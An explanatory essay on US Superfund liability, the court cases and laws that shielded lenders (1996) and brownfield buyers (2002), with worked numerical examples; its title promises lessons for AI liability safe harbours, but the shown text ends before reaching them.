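# Superfund liability, the US Brownfields law and what they suggest for AI liability safe harbours

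## What is Superfund liability, and what is a brownfield?

Superfund is the common name for the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), the 1980 US law on cleaning up sites contaminated with hazardous substances, and for the fund that the law created. The law can make the owner of a contaminated site pay for the cleanup even if the owner did nothing wrong. A brownfield is land whose reuse is complicated by actual or suspected contamination. Superfund matters for brownfields because anyone who took over an old factory site after 1980 risked having to pay to clean up somebody else's pollution.

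Lenders and buyers in particular kept away from brownfields. Congress solved their different legal problems with separate laws, exempting most lenders from liability in 1996 and protecting careful buyers in 2002. The results bear on whether the law should limit AI developers' liability so that fear of lawsuits does not hold back useful work.

### Why Congress passed the law

In the 1970s Americans kept discovering old chemical dumps. Udall (1999) describes several in *Superfund*, a speech he gave as attorney general of New Mexico. In Toone, Tennessee, the pesticide maker Velsicol bought a 242-acre farm and dumped an estimated 16 million gallons of waste there, including some 250,000 drums in shallow trenches. The chemicals got into the drinking water, and people who drank it fell ill. The best-known case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood on and around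 an old chemical dump.

Ordinary law was not getting these places cleaned up. Someone whose land or water had suffered could in principle sue under tort law, the rules on compensation for private wrongs. But most tort claims require proof of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which is hard to prove about a dump that closed decades ago. *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability* (Moffa, 2023) reports that suits over hazardous waste on land were rare before 1980 and that most of the reported cases concerned oil spilled near drinking water. Congress had already passed a separate law on handling new waste, and Superfund was meant to deal with old waste. Representative Jim Florio, one of its drafters, described this division at the signing ceremony in December 1980 (American Presidency Project, *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation,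 and Liability*, 1980).

The plan was to clean up old dumps first and "then argue in court as to who should pay the cost", as Carter (1980) put it in *Solid Waste Disposal Act Amendments of 1980*, a presidential statement from that October. That takes money up front, so Congress set up a fund of $1.6 billion. Much of the money came from fees on the manufacture or import of 42 chemical raw materials (Environmental Law Reporter, 1980). Congress raised the total to $8.5 billion in 1986. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can spend from the fund and then sue to get the money back, or it can order a responsible party (a person or firm that Superfund can make pay) to do the work.

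### Who has to pay, and how much

The liability section of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, names four classes of responsible party:

- the current owner and operator of the site;
- anyone who owned or operated it when the disposal took place;
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of their hazardous substances there, such as a factory that sent its drums to the dump;
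- transporters who took the substances to the site, if they were the ones who chose it.

The first class caused the trouble for brownfields because it depends only on who holds the land now. Read literally, the list places someone who bought after the dumping stopped and sold before the government arrived in neither of the first two classes, but it places the next buyer in the first.

These parties owe the government's cleanup costs, anyone else's necessary cleanup costs, the cost of certain health studies, and damages for harm to natural resources such as fisheries. Three features make this liability unusually heavy.

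Superfund liability is strict, which means nobody has to prove fault. A firm cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful or followed industry standards, according to EPA's *Superfund Liability*. The government also does not have to trace a leak to a particular firm's barrels. According to EPA's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?*, it is enough that waste of the same type as the firm's was found at a site with a release or a threatened release.

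Superfund liability is retroactive, so it covers what people did before the law existed. The one exception, which does not apply to cleanup costs, is that nobody owes natural resource damages if both the release and the damage happened wholly before 11 December 1980.

Superfund liability is also joint and several. When the harm cannot be divided, each responsible party is liable for the whole cost, and the government can collect all of it from any one of them. A party that can show which part of the harm it caused owes only that part. None of these three labels appears in the statute's list of who is liable for what. Federal courts settled on strict and on joint and several liability in a series of rulings in the 1980s. The Justice Department's December 1990 Supreme Court brief, *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner v. The United States of America*, cites these rulings in a footnote.

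In an invented example, three firms, Ash, Birch and Cole, ran a metal-plating works one after another and let solvents soak into the ground. Ash and Birch later went bankrupt and have no assets left. In 1985 a developer, Dunn, bought the empty site from Cole. Dunn has never spilled anything. EPA then finds the solvents in the groundwater and spends $10 million on the cleanup.

| Party | Link to the site | Share of the waste | Most that EPA can bill | What EPA can collect |
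|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Operator, 1950–1962 | 50% | $10 million | Nothing |
| Birch | Operator, 1962–1971 | 30% | $10 million | Nothing |
| Cole | Operator, 1971–1978 | 20% | $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Dunn | Current owner | None | $10 million | Up to $10 million |

EPA can collect no more than $10 million in total, plus interest, but it can choose whom to collect it from. If it sends Cole the whole bill, Cole owes all of it, even though it left only a fifth of the waste, and even if it ran the works as carefully as anyone did in the 1970s. Cole can sue Dunn for a contribution, but a claim against Ash or Birch is worth nothing. If Cole can prove that its solvents stayed in one corner of the site and cost $2 million to remove, its bill falls to $2 million, and EPA can pursue Dunn for the other $8 million. If Dunn has only $1 million, the fund covers the remaining $7 million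 with money from taxpayers and chemical firms.

Ash and Birch are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they caused. Joint and several liability is largely a way to deal with such firms by moving their share to whoever can still pay. It does nothing about the fact that a firm with little to lose has less reason to be careful.

The table shows the legal maximum, and EPA often asked for less. According to Udall, it had settled with about 15,000 minor contributors by the late 1990s, and liable parties were carrying out about 72 percent of the long-term cleanup work. He argued that this was fairer than leaving the cost to taxpayers or to the people living next to the dumps. Udall was defending the law against attempts to weaken it, and his argument is much stronger for Cole than for Dunn. A party that ignores a cleanup order without sufficient cause may owe punitive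 damages of up to three times what the fund spends as a result, on top of the cost itself, which for Dunn could mean another $30 million.

### The original ways out

The 1980 law had very few defences. A responsible party could avoid liability by proving that the release and the damage were "caused solely by" an act of God (roughly, an exceptional natural disaster), an act of war, or a third party. The third-party defence seems closest to Dunn's situation, but it fails if the third party acted in connection with a direct or indirect contract with the defendant, and Dunn bought the land from Cole under a contract of sale. The defendant also has to prove that it took due care with the substances and precautions against the third party's foreseeable acts.

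Congress loosened Superfund liability slightly in 1986 by adding a defence for innocent landowners. It protects an owner who did not know about the contamination despite having made "all appropriate inquiries", meaning an investigation of the site's past. But a buyer whose investigation finds contamination knows about it and cannot use the defence. The defence therefore did not help anyone who wanted to buy a site they knew was contaminated, clean it up and build on it. Congress closed that gap in 2002.

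Lenders had better protection, at least on paper, under the secured creditor exemption. A mortgage gives a bank a claim on the land, and in some arrangements the lender holds the legal title until the borrower has paid. In a passage the Justice Department quoted, Representative Harsha, who proposed the exemption, explained that the first draft of the bill had "inadvertently" made such title-holders liable. The law's definition of "owner or operator" therefore leaves out a person who holds "indicia of ownership" (such as a deed or a mortgage) "primarily to protect his security interest" in a site, provided they do so "without participating in the management" of it.

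This exemption for lenders is an early example of a safe harbour, a rule that protects from liability anyone who meets stated conditions. The condition here was to stay out of management, but the law did not define what that meant. Suppose a bank lent Dunn the purchase price. If it only collected the repayments, it was safe. It was unclear whether the bank would still be protected if Dunn fell behind and it started approving each payment he made, or told him to sell the machinery. It was also unclear whether the bank would keep its protection if it foreclosed and became the owner, and whether it would still be holding the land primarily to protect its loan a year later, while it waited for a better price. By 1990, a trial judge and an appeals court had read the management condition differently in the same case.

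Congress made things worse by combining two bills. In the House bill, the exemption applied only to the word "owner", and "operator" had its own definition. The Senate bill defined "owner or operator" as one phrase and had no exemption. The final law used the Senate's phrase and the House's exemption, so an exemption written to protect people who merely held title now also affected who counted as an operator. The rest of the definition didn't help, because it describes an owner or operator of a site on land as any person "owning or operating" it. A federal judge remarked on this "circularity" in a ruling reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter (1993).

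### Brownfields and the National Priorities List

The legal definition of a brownfield, which dates from 2002, covers land that is harder to build on or reuse because of the "presence or potential presence" of hazardous substances or other pollution. Because potential presence is enough, a clean site can be a brownfield if enough people suspect that it is contaminated. Typical examples are closed petrol stations, dry cleaners, warehouses and old mills. The category does not match Superfund liability exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Brownfields Program* (2026) notes that some petrol-contaminated land counts as a brownfield, although Superfund does not apply to petroleum.

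The places most people think of as "Superfund sites" are a much smaller group, those on the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the contaminated sites that most need federal attention. Most sites get there by scoring at least 28.50 on a hazard scale that covers groundwater, surface water, soil and air, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. The first list, in 1983, had 406 sites. EPA counted 1,343 at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and after a few additions and deletions the number is now about 1,340. EPA estimated that the average cleanup cost in the mid-1990s was $26 million, according to *Barriers to Brownfield Redevelopment*, by Congress's audit office (GAO). Most brownfields are far less contaminated than these sites.

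Superfund liability is the same whether or not a site is on the list. Listing a site allows EPA to pay for a permanent cleanup out of the fund. GAO's *Reuse of Urban Industrial Sites* (1995) notes that the same liability rules apply to sites with lower-level contamination. The buyer of a slightly contaminated warehouse plot was therefore subject to the rules that Congress wrote with Love Canal in mind.

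The number of brownfields in the US is usually put at between 450,000 and 1 million, which would be over 300 for every site on the National Priorities List. This estimate comes from GAO's *Brownfield Redevelopment* (2004). According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, GAO compiled it from earlier inventories of hazardous waste sites and from state, local and interest-group work. The lower figure was in use before the 2002 law, when a Senate committee credited it to the US Conference of Mayors and others. No national inventory exists, and the 2002 law widened the definition to include homes, old mines and drug laboratories, which the earlier surveys had left out. EPA still uses the range because nobody has produced a better one. I would treat it as little more than a sign that brownfields are very common, and any claim about what share of them has come back into use relies on a guess at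 the total.

The number also doesn't measure how much of this land was idle because of the law, though some of it surely was. In GAO's 1995 interviews, an official at a large Pittsburgh bank said the bank had chosen not to foreclose on some properties for fear of the cleanup liability, and some owners preferred to leave land empty because a sale would mean an inspection. This looks like over-caution, which means avoiding an activity because of the liability it might bring, even though its total benefits exceed its total costs. Suppose that building on a site would create $2 million of value after all the costs of the project. The old waste is already in the ground, so buying the land does not add to it. But a buyer who sees a one in four chance of a $10 million cleanup bill expects to lose $2.5 million on average, and so doesn't buy. Other sites were empty for reasons that no change in liability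 law would have fixed, such as the poor road access, ugliness and reputation for crime that city and state officials described to GAO.

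## Why did lenders refuse contaminated land, and how did the law reassure them?

If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on land, the bank's standard remedy is to foreclose, which means taking the land and selling it to recover the debt. On a contaminated site, this could leave the bank owing the cost of the cleanup, unless the secured creditor exemption still protected it. Courts considered several times between 1985 and 1990 how much a lender could do before it lost that protection. Four of the cases show why a lender who read all the rulings still could not be sure what was safe.

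### Four court cases

In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), the government sued the Mirabiles, the current owners of a failed paint factory that EPA had cleaned up. The Mirabiles in turn tried to make the factory's lenders pay. One lender, American Bank and Trust, had foreclosed, won the auction and passed its winning bid to the Mirabiles four months later. According to Schott's *Lender Liability Under CERCLA*, the bank had in the meantime boarded up windows, changed the locks, asked what it would cost to dispose of some drums of waste, and shown the place to possible buyers. The judge thought any prudent lender would have done this, and ruled that the bank was not liable. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Mirabile* (1985) gives the test for liability as control over the "nuts-and-bolts operation" of the site. The financial power to control how a borrower disposed of its waste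 was not enough.

The judge would not dismiss the case against a second lender, Mellon Bank, without a trial, though he called it "slender". Mellon's staff had at one point visited the factory every week and given instructions about manufacturing and personnel. According to *Where Will It End?*, a 1991 law review article, the judge also conceded that making lenders pay would help the government recover its money and might lead to better management of such sites, but he thought Congress should decide whether to do so.

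In *United States v. Maryland Bank & Trust Co*, Northrop (1986) was much harder on a bank that had foreclosed. In 1980 the bank lent Mark McLeod $335,000 to buy a 117-acre farm from his parents, who had allowed hazardous waste to be dumped there in the early 1970s. McLeod soon stopped paying. The bank bought the farm at the foreclosure auction in May 1982 for $381,500 and still owned it a year later, when McLeod told the county about the waste. EPA gave the bank a deadline to deal with the waste, but the bank declined. EPA then removed 237 drums and 1,180 tons of soil for about $552,000, over one and a half times the original loan.

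Northrop held that the exemption did not cover the bank. It protects someone who holds ownership to secure a debt, and the bank no longer did so once its mortgage turned into full ownership at the auction. He also worried that a protected bank could make a windfall. Other bidders would avoid a contaminated site for fear of liability, so the bank could buy it cheaply, let taxpayers clean it up, and sell it at a profit. He thought this would turn Superfund into "an insurance scheme for financial institutions", which could protect themselves by investigating land before lending on it. The windfall is a real problem, but it justifies only taking back the increase in the land's value, not charging the bank for the whole cleanup, which can cost far more than the land will ever be worth.

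The ruling applied to a bank that had kept the land for nearly four years, and Northrop did not decide whether one that sold quickly would be liable. In 1993, the appeals court for the region ruled that a bank was not liable after it had foreclosed, held the title for over seven months and sold to the first able buyer (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. McLamb*, 1993).

Until 1990, a lender could limit its loss to the amount it had lent by staying out of the borrower's daily business and not foreclosing on contaminated land when the loan went bad. *CERCLA's Web of Liability Ensnares Secured Lenders* (1991) describes this as the accepted position before the Fleet Factors case. That case put it in doubt, because the lender faced liability even though it had never foreclosed on the land.

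Fleet, a finance company, advanced money to Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia, against unpaid bills owed by the printer's customers. In return, Fleet took a security interest in the printer's land, stock and machinery. The printer stopped work in 1981. Fleet foreclosed on some of the stock and equipment, hired a firm called Baldwin to auction it, and let another firm, Nix, strip out what was left. EPA arrived in 1984 and found about 700 leaking drums of dyes and chemicals, vats of sodium cyanide, and 44 truckloads of crumbling asbestos. It spent about $375,000 on the cleanup, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and sued Fleet.

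The government argued that any participation in management should end a lender's protection. Fleet wanted the Mirabile test, under which a lender could take part in financial decisions as long as it stayed out of daily operations. In May 1990 the appeals court chose a standard between the two. A lender could be liable if it took part in the borrower's financial management "to a degree indicating a capacity to influence" the treatment of hazardous waste. Its involvement only had to be broad enough to suggest that it could affect decisions about waste if it wanted to, even if it had never made such a decision or run the site.

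This alarmed lenders because almost any bank with a large loan to a struggling firm has some capacity to influence it. A firm that needs the bank's money to pay next month's wages will usually do what the bank asks. The appeals court hoped that the threat of liability would make lenders check how their borrowers handled waste. *Lender Liability Under CERCLA Deserves More Than a Fleeting Glance* (Perkins, 1991) described this as an attempt to "commission lenders as environmental police". But a bank that found leaking drums and pressed the borrower to remove them would also create evidence of its influence, so it might be safer for the bank to know less and do less.

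The ruling was not quite as bad for lenders as many of them thought. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990) notes that neither monitoring a borrower nor getting involved occasionally to protect the loan was enough to make a lender liable. The Justice Department made the same point when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear Fleet's appeal. It accused the lenders of leaving out half of the key sentence, which required involvement in management as well as the ability to affect decisions about waste. The department's reading was fair, but loan officers still had to guess how much involvement was too much, because the court had not said.

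In August 1990 another appeals court gave lenders more reassurance. The Port of St. Helens, a public body in Oregon, held the deed to a lead recycling plant as part of a bond financing. The company running the plant paid rent that matched the payments due on the bonds, and it could buy the plant for $100 after paying them off. When the plant failed, the company's shareholders tried to make the port pay towards the cleanup. In *In re Bergsoe Metal Corporation*, Kozinski (1990) held for the court that the port was a secured creditor and that a lender loses its protection only if it actually manages a site. The port had the right to inspect the plant and to take it back, but it had never used these rights. The court reasoned that nearly all lenders have such rights and all lenders encourage the projects they finance, so the exemption would protect nobody if that counted as management.

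Kozinski said that the Fleet Factors court also required actual management, and he left the exact boundary "for another day". He did not have to rule on the bank in the deal, which had agreed to put a new manager in charge when the plant got into trouble. Lenders still did not know how far they could go when trying to rescue a borrower, which is when they are most involved in its business. The Supreme Court declined to hear Fleet's appeal in 1991.

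### What the risk did to a loan

Suppose that in 1990 a bank is considering a five-year, $1 million loan secured by an old factory site. It would charge 10 percent interest and pay its depositors 7 percent, so it would keep $30,000 a year, or $150,000 over the five years. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the bank will end up with a $10 million cleanup bill. That bill would be in line with estimates of the time. *CERCLA's Web of Liability Ensnares Secured Lenders* gives $10 million to $12 million as a possible average for potential Superfund sites outside the worst 2,500.

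The expected cost of the bill is 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000. This is more than three times what the bank keeps and equals all the interest the borrower will pay. If the law limits the bank's loss to the money it lent, the worst outcome is that the land becomes worthless, the borrower goes bankrupt and the bank loses $1 million. At the same 5 percent chance, the bank's expected loss is $50,000.

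| | Lender may owe the cleanup | Lender can lose only the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if things go wrong | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss at a 5% chance | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| What the bank keeps over five years | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected result | Loss of $350,000 | Gain of $100,000 |
| Chance of trouble at which the bank breaks even | 1.5% | 15% |
| Interest rate needed to cover deposits and the expected loss | 17% | 8% |

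The first column leaves out the loss of the loan itself, which would make the figures slightly worse. It is also based on a bank that cares only about averages. A bank with $15 million of capital will not want to risk $10 million of it on one customer, whatever the odds. A bank can't solve the problem just by charging 17 percent, because most borrowers with a sound project would go elsewhere or give up.

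The 5 percent is the product of several chances. Someone has to find serious contamination, the bank has to lose its exemption, and EPA or another party has to choose the bank as the one to pay. Suppose instead that 5 percent is only the chance of the contamination coming to light, and that the bank would then have a one in five chance of losing its exemption and paying the bill. Its expected cost falls to $100,000, and the loan is worth making. If the second chance is four in five, the expected cost is $400,000, and the loan is not worth making. A bank that cannot tell which chance is closer to the truth has good reason to refuse. The meaning of a few words in the exemption therefore mattered a great deal to lenders, including the great majority who would never be sued.

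### How many loans did lenders refuse?

The most quoted evidence is a survey from about 1991 by the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group. American Banker's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reported that, in preliminary results, 63 percent of the 7,041 lenders who replied had rejected loan applications because they feared liability for hazardous waste. If the newspaper printed the number of replies correctly, it was more than half the number of commercial banks in the country, which would be remarkable for a voluntary survey.

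The 63 percent is the share of lenders who had rejected any applications for this reason, not the share of applications that were rejected. A bank that had turned down two dry cleaners in ten years would count the same as one that had stopped lending to factories altogether. The figure also doesn't show whether the rejected applicants borrowed from another lender. Banks that had dealt with the problem were probably more likely to reply, which would overstate how common it was. But a survey of rejections also misses everyone who never applied, which would understate the problem. Alfred Pollard, a senior vice president at the bank Security Pacific, gave this as the reason the problem was hard to measure, telling the newspaper that "the word gets out on the street".

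American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks* reported a smaller but more detailed survey, in which an environmental insurer questioned 30 of the country's top commercial mortgage banking firms. Fear of environmental risks had delayed transactions for 87 percent of the firms, and 40 percent had pulled out of deals at the last moment because they feared having to pay for a cleanup. But 70 percent had also found unsuspected problems on properties for which they had arranged loans. Some of their caution was therefore sensible, since contaminated land is worth less as security under any liability rule. The survey may overstate the problem, because the insurer had a product to sell to worried lenders.

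Bankers presented their complaint to Congress as a problem for small businesses. A report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, listed petrol stations, dry cleaners, pest control firms and printers among the hardest hit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* reported in 1990 that petrol station owners were struggling to borrow the $75,000 to $150,000 they needed to bring their tanks up to federal standards. Superfund doesn't cover petroleum, so either lenders had become wary of loans the law didn't affect, or they were also worried about other laws. Federal rules on underground tanks and state cleanup laws could also make an owner pay. The Federal Reserve's *Environmental Liability* (October 1991), a letter to bank supervisors, warned that banks were increasingly exposed to cleanup costs under Superfund and mentioned these other sources of liability.

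Critics thought the banks were using small business as a cover for their usual wish for less regulation. Multinational Monitor (1991) noted that the president of the New York State Bankers Association testified about the harm to small firms but gave only one example of a bank refusing a loan. The rest of his testimony was about the burden on banks and the cost of environmental audits.

GAO's view was closer to the bankers'. Its 1995 and 1996 reports on brownfields concluded that Superfund liability made lenders, developers and owners unwilling to invest in such land. The 1995 report drew on interviews, including the one with the official at the Pittsburgh bank. Such interviews are good evidence of why lenders held back, but they cannot show how often they did, or how much land stayed empty as a result, which later studies tried to measure.

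Taken together, this is convincing evidence that many lenders refused some loans because of Superfund, but it does not show how many loans they refused.

### Was the fear greater than the risk?

There is even less evidence on how many lenders had paid for a cleanup. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1990 that the government had "rarely" tried to make lenders pay, and had generally done so only when they were deeply involved in running a site. It added that Fleet and its supporters, who wrote of a "shock wave throughout the country", had offered no evidence of economic harm. The department was arguing against a lender, but the small number of reported cases supports its description. Of the five lenders in the four cases above, courts let off two, sent one to trial, and found that two had lost the exemption. One of those two had owned the land for years, and the other had hired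 contractors who made the pollution worse.

The bills in these two cases were also much smaller than $10 million. A 5 percent chance of having to pay the $552,000 bill in the Maryland case has an expected cost of about $28,000, which a bank could cover by charging a slightly higher interest rate.

However, lenders may have faced few lawsuits because they refused the loans that would have led to them. Oliver Ireland, a lawyer for the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that lenders' reaction was "not to incur a lot of liability cases but to curtail credit". EPA's restraint also didn't protect lenders from private lawsuits. In both Mirabile and Bergsoe, private parties facing a cleanup bill had brought the lenders into the case, hoping to share the cost.

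Lenders that only collected payments almost certainly feared liability more than the risk justified, since none of the four courts made such a lender pay. The risk was more serious for a lender that might have to foreclose or rescue a failing firm, and nobody making a five-year loan can rule that out. Lenders therefore had a reasonable case for clearer rules, even though the chance of a ruinous bill was small.

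### EPA's 1992 rule and the end of the Fleet case

Lenders wanted Congress to change the law. According to Perkins, they had the support of the FDIC, the Small Business Administration and the Resolution Trust Corporation, a federal agency that was selling the assets of failed savings banks. These agencies had their own loans and foreclosed property to protect. EPA preferred to write a rule explaining the existing exemption, and an unusual alliance of environmental groups and chemical firms sided with EPA. The chemical firms had an interest in keeping the law as it was because, under joint and several liability, each lender that escaped left one fewer party to share the cleanup bill.

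EPA's rule, which took effect on 29 April 1992, divided a lender's dealings into making the loan, monitoring it, working out a solution with a borrower in trouble, and foreclosing. Before foreclosure, a lender counted as taking part in management only if it made the decisions about environmental compliance or took control of the borrower's operations much as a manager would. Financial or administrative control was not enough. After foreclosure, the lender could wind up the business, protect the property and prepare it for sale.

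The judge in the Fleet case had paused it to wait for EPA's rule, so the trial that followed was a good test of how the rule worked. Bowen (1993), in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*, first considered the period between the printer's closure and the auctioneers' arrival. During that time Fleet was the only party making decisions about the plant. It sent money for the wages of a skeleton crew, paid some of the printer's bills, helped to settle disputes with customers, and approved every shipment of the remaining cloth. Bowen found that a reasonable lender trying to recover its money would have done much the same, so the exemption still applied. In 1990 the appeals court had described Fleet's alleged involvement in the printer's finances as "pervasive, if not complete", and had thought it could make Fleet liable. After hearing the evidence and applying EPA's rule, Bowen found that this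 involvement did not make Fleet liable.

Fleet lost because of what its contractors did. Baldwin moved several hundred corroded drums into corners of the plant to make room for the auction, and burst one of them. Nix's workers then crushed drums with tractors, chopped asbestos insulation off the machinery with hatchets, and stayed for over eighteen months. Fleet objected that more than 1,000 chemicals count as hazardous substances, so nobody could clear out a factory without handling some. Bowen accepted that a lender could handle small amounts in the course of a sale, but many of these drums had warning labels and were visibly leaking.

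In the case that had frightened lenders most, the lender thus ended up paying for damage that its own agents had done. American Banker's *Ruling Guides Lenders in Preserving Exemption from Cleanup Liability* said lenders could now be heavily involved in winding down a borrower's business, but should not touch any obvious danger they came across unless EPA or a state agency was supervising.

Lenders had this clarity for less than two years. In February 1994 a federal appeals court annulled the rule in *Kelley v. EPA*. Michigan's attorney general, Frank Kelley, had challenged it together with the Chemical Manufacturers Association, although the chemical industry had earlier preferred a rule to a new law. The court held that Congress had given judges, not EPA, the power to decide who was liable under Superfund. EPA could choose whom it sued, but it could not stop a private party from suing a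 lender or tell a judge how to decide the case. EPA and the Justice Department announced in 1995 that they would keep following the rule in their own enforcement. That helped lenders worried about being sued by the government, but it did not protect those sued by private parties, as the Mirabiles' banks had been.

### The 1996 Act

Only Congress could protect lenders against everyone, and it did so in September 1996 with the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act. Buzbee (1996), in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, found it "buried deep" in an appropriations act several thousand pages long, which President Clinton signed as the session was ending. The lender law made the first significant amendments to Superfund in a decade. Its text came from the banking committees, and Congress passed it with little public debate, while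 attempts at wider Superfund reform had stalled. Lenders had asked for a narrow change and had powerful allies. Congress did not protect buyers of contaminated land until 2002.

The Act put most of EPA's annulled rule into the statute. Taking part in management now means "actually participating" in it. Having the capacity to influence a site, or a right to control it that the lender has never used, is not enough, so Congress rejected the Fleet Factors test almost word for word. While the borrower still has possession of the site, a lender loses the exemption only if it does one of the following:

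- it makes the decisions about environmental compliance, to the point of taking responsibility for how the site handles or disposes of hazardous substances;
- it exercises control like a manager's, taking responsibility for day-to-day environmental compliance or for all or nearly all of the site's other operations.

The Act also lists things a lender may do without losing its protection, provided they do not amount to management in this sense. The lender can inspect the site, require the borrower to clean up contamination, give financial advice, renegotiate the loan and enforce its terms. Banks therefore now have much less reason to avoid finding out about contamination.

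These provisions settle most of the doubts about the liability of the bank that lent Dunn the money for his old metal-plating works. If Dunn falls behind on the loan and the bank starts to approve each payment he makes, it is performing a financial function, which the Act treats as separate from running the site. The bank can also advise him to sell the machinery. But if its staff start telling his workers where to put the solvents, the bank risks liability for the cleanup.

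The bank may also foreclose, as long as it did not take part in management beforehand. It can then keep the business going or wind it up, carry out a cleanup under official supervision, and do what is needed to protect the property and prepare it for sale. In return, it must try to sell or otherwise dispose of the site at the "earliest practicable, commercially reasonable time", taking account of the market and legal requirements. This partly addresses Northrop's worry about banks that hold land while taxpayers make it more valuable. A bank that keeps the site on the market for a year without a decent offer should be safe, but one that rejects reasonable offers because it expects prices to rise is taking a risk.

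The statute sets no deadline for selling the property. EPA's 1992 rule was more exact. A lender could show that it was trying to sell by listing the property within twelve months, and could lose its protection by rejecting a fair offer. The statute's looser wording suits sites that are hard to sell, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a bank has tried hard enough.

Congress applied the changes to any claim that the courts had not finally decided. It gave lenders similar protection under the federal law on underground petroleum tanks, which mattered for petrol stations. It also generally limited trustees' liability to the assets they held in trust. State cleanup laws were separate, so lenders still had to check the rules where the land was.

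Lenders could also still be liable for their own actions. The Act's exemption only stops a lender from counting as an owner or operator, and Superfund also covers anyone who arranges for the disposal of hazardous substances. Bowen had found that Fleet's agreements with Baldwin and Nix amounted to arranging for disposal, and he rejected that ground for liability only because he had already classed Fleet as an owner. A lender that hired similar contractors today could be held liable for arranging disposal even if the exemption applied. The Act most helped lenders who had only financed a site. They now had less reason to worry about what their borrowers did with waste, so economists later looked for a rise in pollution.

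The Act did not reduce the borrower's liability. Dunn's bank could now lend to him without expecting a bill from EPA, but Dunn still owed the full cost of cleaning up other firms' pollution. Someone who may have to pay $10 million for a cleanup is unlikely to repay a $1 million loan, so a careful bank still had a good reason to turn him down.

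## What did the 2002 Brownfields law protect, and on what conditions?

The 1996 Act protected lenders but not the buyers they lent to, and the innocent landowner defence did not protect a buyer who had found contamination. *CERCLA's Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense*, a guide by the law firm Taft, calls the innocent landowner defence a buyer's only hope before 2002. This slightly exaggerates, since some buyers made agreements with EPA or joined state cleanup programmes, but neither option worked well for an ordinary brownfield.

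### Agreements and state programmes before 2002

In 1989 EPA began to offer prospective purchaser agreements, in which it promised not to sue a buyer over existing contamination. The buyer had to pay for a substantial part of the cleanup or do some of the work. In 1995 EPA began to let buyers contribute less if the project brought other public benefits, such as jobs. Even so, it had signed only about 160 to 170 agreements by 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* (2003).

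The number was low partly because EPA would only sign if it had acted at the site or expected to. Guariglia, Ford and DaRosa (2002) pointed out in *The Small Business Liability Relief and Brownfields Revitalization Act* that this excluded a great many sites. The buyer of an old warehouse that EPA had never visited could not get a promise that EPA would not act there. From 1996 EPA also wrote "comfort letters", which told buyers how likely it was to act at a site, but these did not bind it.

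Many states had meanwhile set up voluntary cleanup programmes. Typically, someone who wanted to reuse a site cleaned it to a state-approved standard, and the state agreed not to require more. *Brownfields Revitalization* (Johnson and Parker, 2004) describes a 1997 North Carolina law that protected buyers and sellers who had not caused the contamination, provided they cleaned the land enough for its planned use. But a state could only make promises about its own law, so under Superfund EPA could still demand more work, and a private party could still seek a contribution to its cleanup costs.

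### How the law passed

Congress dealt with these problems in the Small Business Liability Relief and Brownfields Revitalization Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 11 January 2002. The Act combined two bills. EPA's *Summary of the Small Business Liability Relief and Brownfields Revitalization Act* records that the Senate passed the brownfields bill by 99 votes to 0 in April 2001 and the House passed the small business bill by 419 to 0 in May. The bills left the main polluters liable, which probably made the legislation easier to support than the wider Superfund reforms that had failed in the 1990s.

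The small business part of the law protected people who had added very little to the worst sites. They no longer had to pay for cleaning up a site on the National Priorities List if they had sent it less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material, at least partly before April 2001. Households, small firms and small non-profits received similar protection for ordinary rubbish. A private party that sues one of these contributors and loses because of the exemption must pay the other side's legal costs.

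The brownfields part of the Act protected buyers, put EPA's existing grant programme into law, and limited EPA's power at sites in state programmes. Because the same Act provided both liability relief and public money, their effects are hard to separate.

### What a buyer has to do

A bona fide prospective purchaser is a buyer who knows that land may be contaminated but is protected by meeting the conditions of the 2002 law. Dunn, who bought the old metal-plating works in 1985, can't use this protection because it covers only purchases after 11 January 2002. Suppose instead that EPA had not yet found the solvents when Dunn sold the works to another developer, Evans, in 2010. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, she must meet these conditions by the time she buys:

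- all disposal of hazardous substances at the site happened before she bought it;
- she has made all appropriate inquiries into its past;
- she is not liable for the site in some other way, and has no family, corporate or financial tie to anyone who is, apart from the documents that sell or finance the land.

The last condition stops a polluter like Cole from escaping its liability by selling the land to a relative or a sister company.

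After the purchase, Evans has continuing duties:

- to give all the notices that the law requires about the hazardous substances she finds;
- to take "reasonable steps" to stop any continuing release, prevent any threatened one, and limit people's and wildlife's exposure to what has already escaped;
- to cooperate with whoever is cleaning up the site, give them access, and not get in their way;
- to obey restrictions on how the land may be used, such as a ban on drilling wells;
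- to answer official requests for information and subpoenas.

If someone sues, Evans has to prove that she more likely than not met each condition. The protection applies automatically if she did, without EPA's prior approval, which makes it much cheaper to obtain than a negotiated agreement. But she may not know for certain whether she is protected until a court decides, perhaps many years later.

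The protection covers Evans only as an owner or operator. If she sends drums of solvent to a dump elsewhere, she can still be liable for arranging their disposal. In 2018 Congress rewrote the definition to make clear that tenants can qualify too. Tenants can rely on the landlord's protection or meet the conditions on their own. If the landlord loses protection through no fault of the tenant, the tenant can stay protected by meeting every condition except the inquiries.

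### All appropriate inquiries in one purchase

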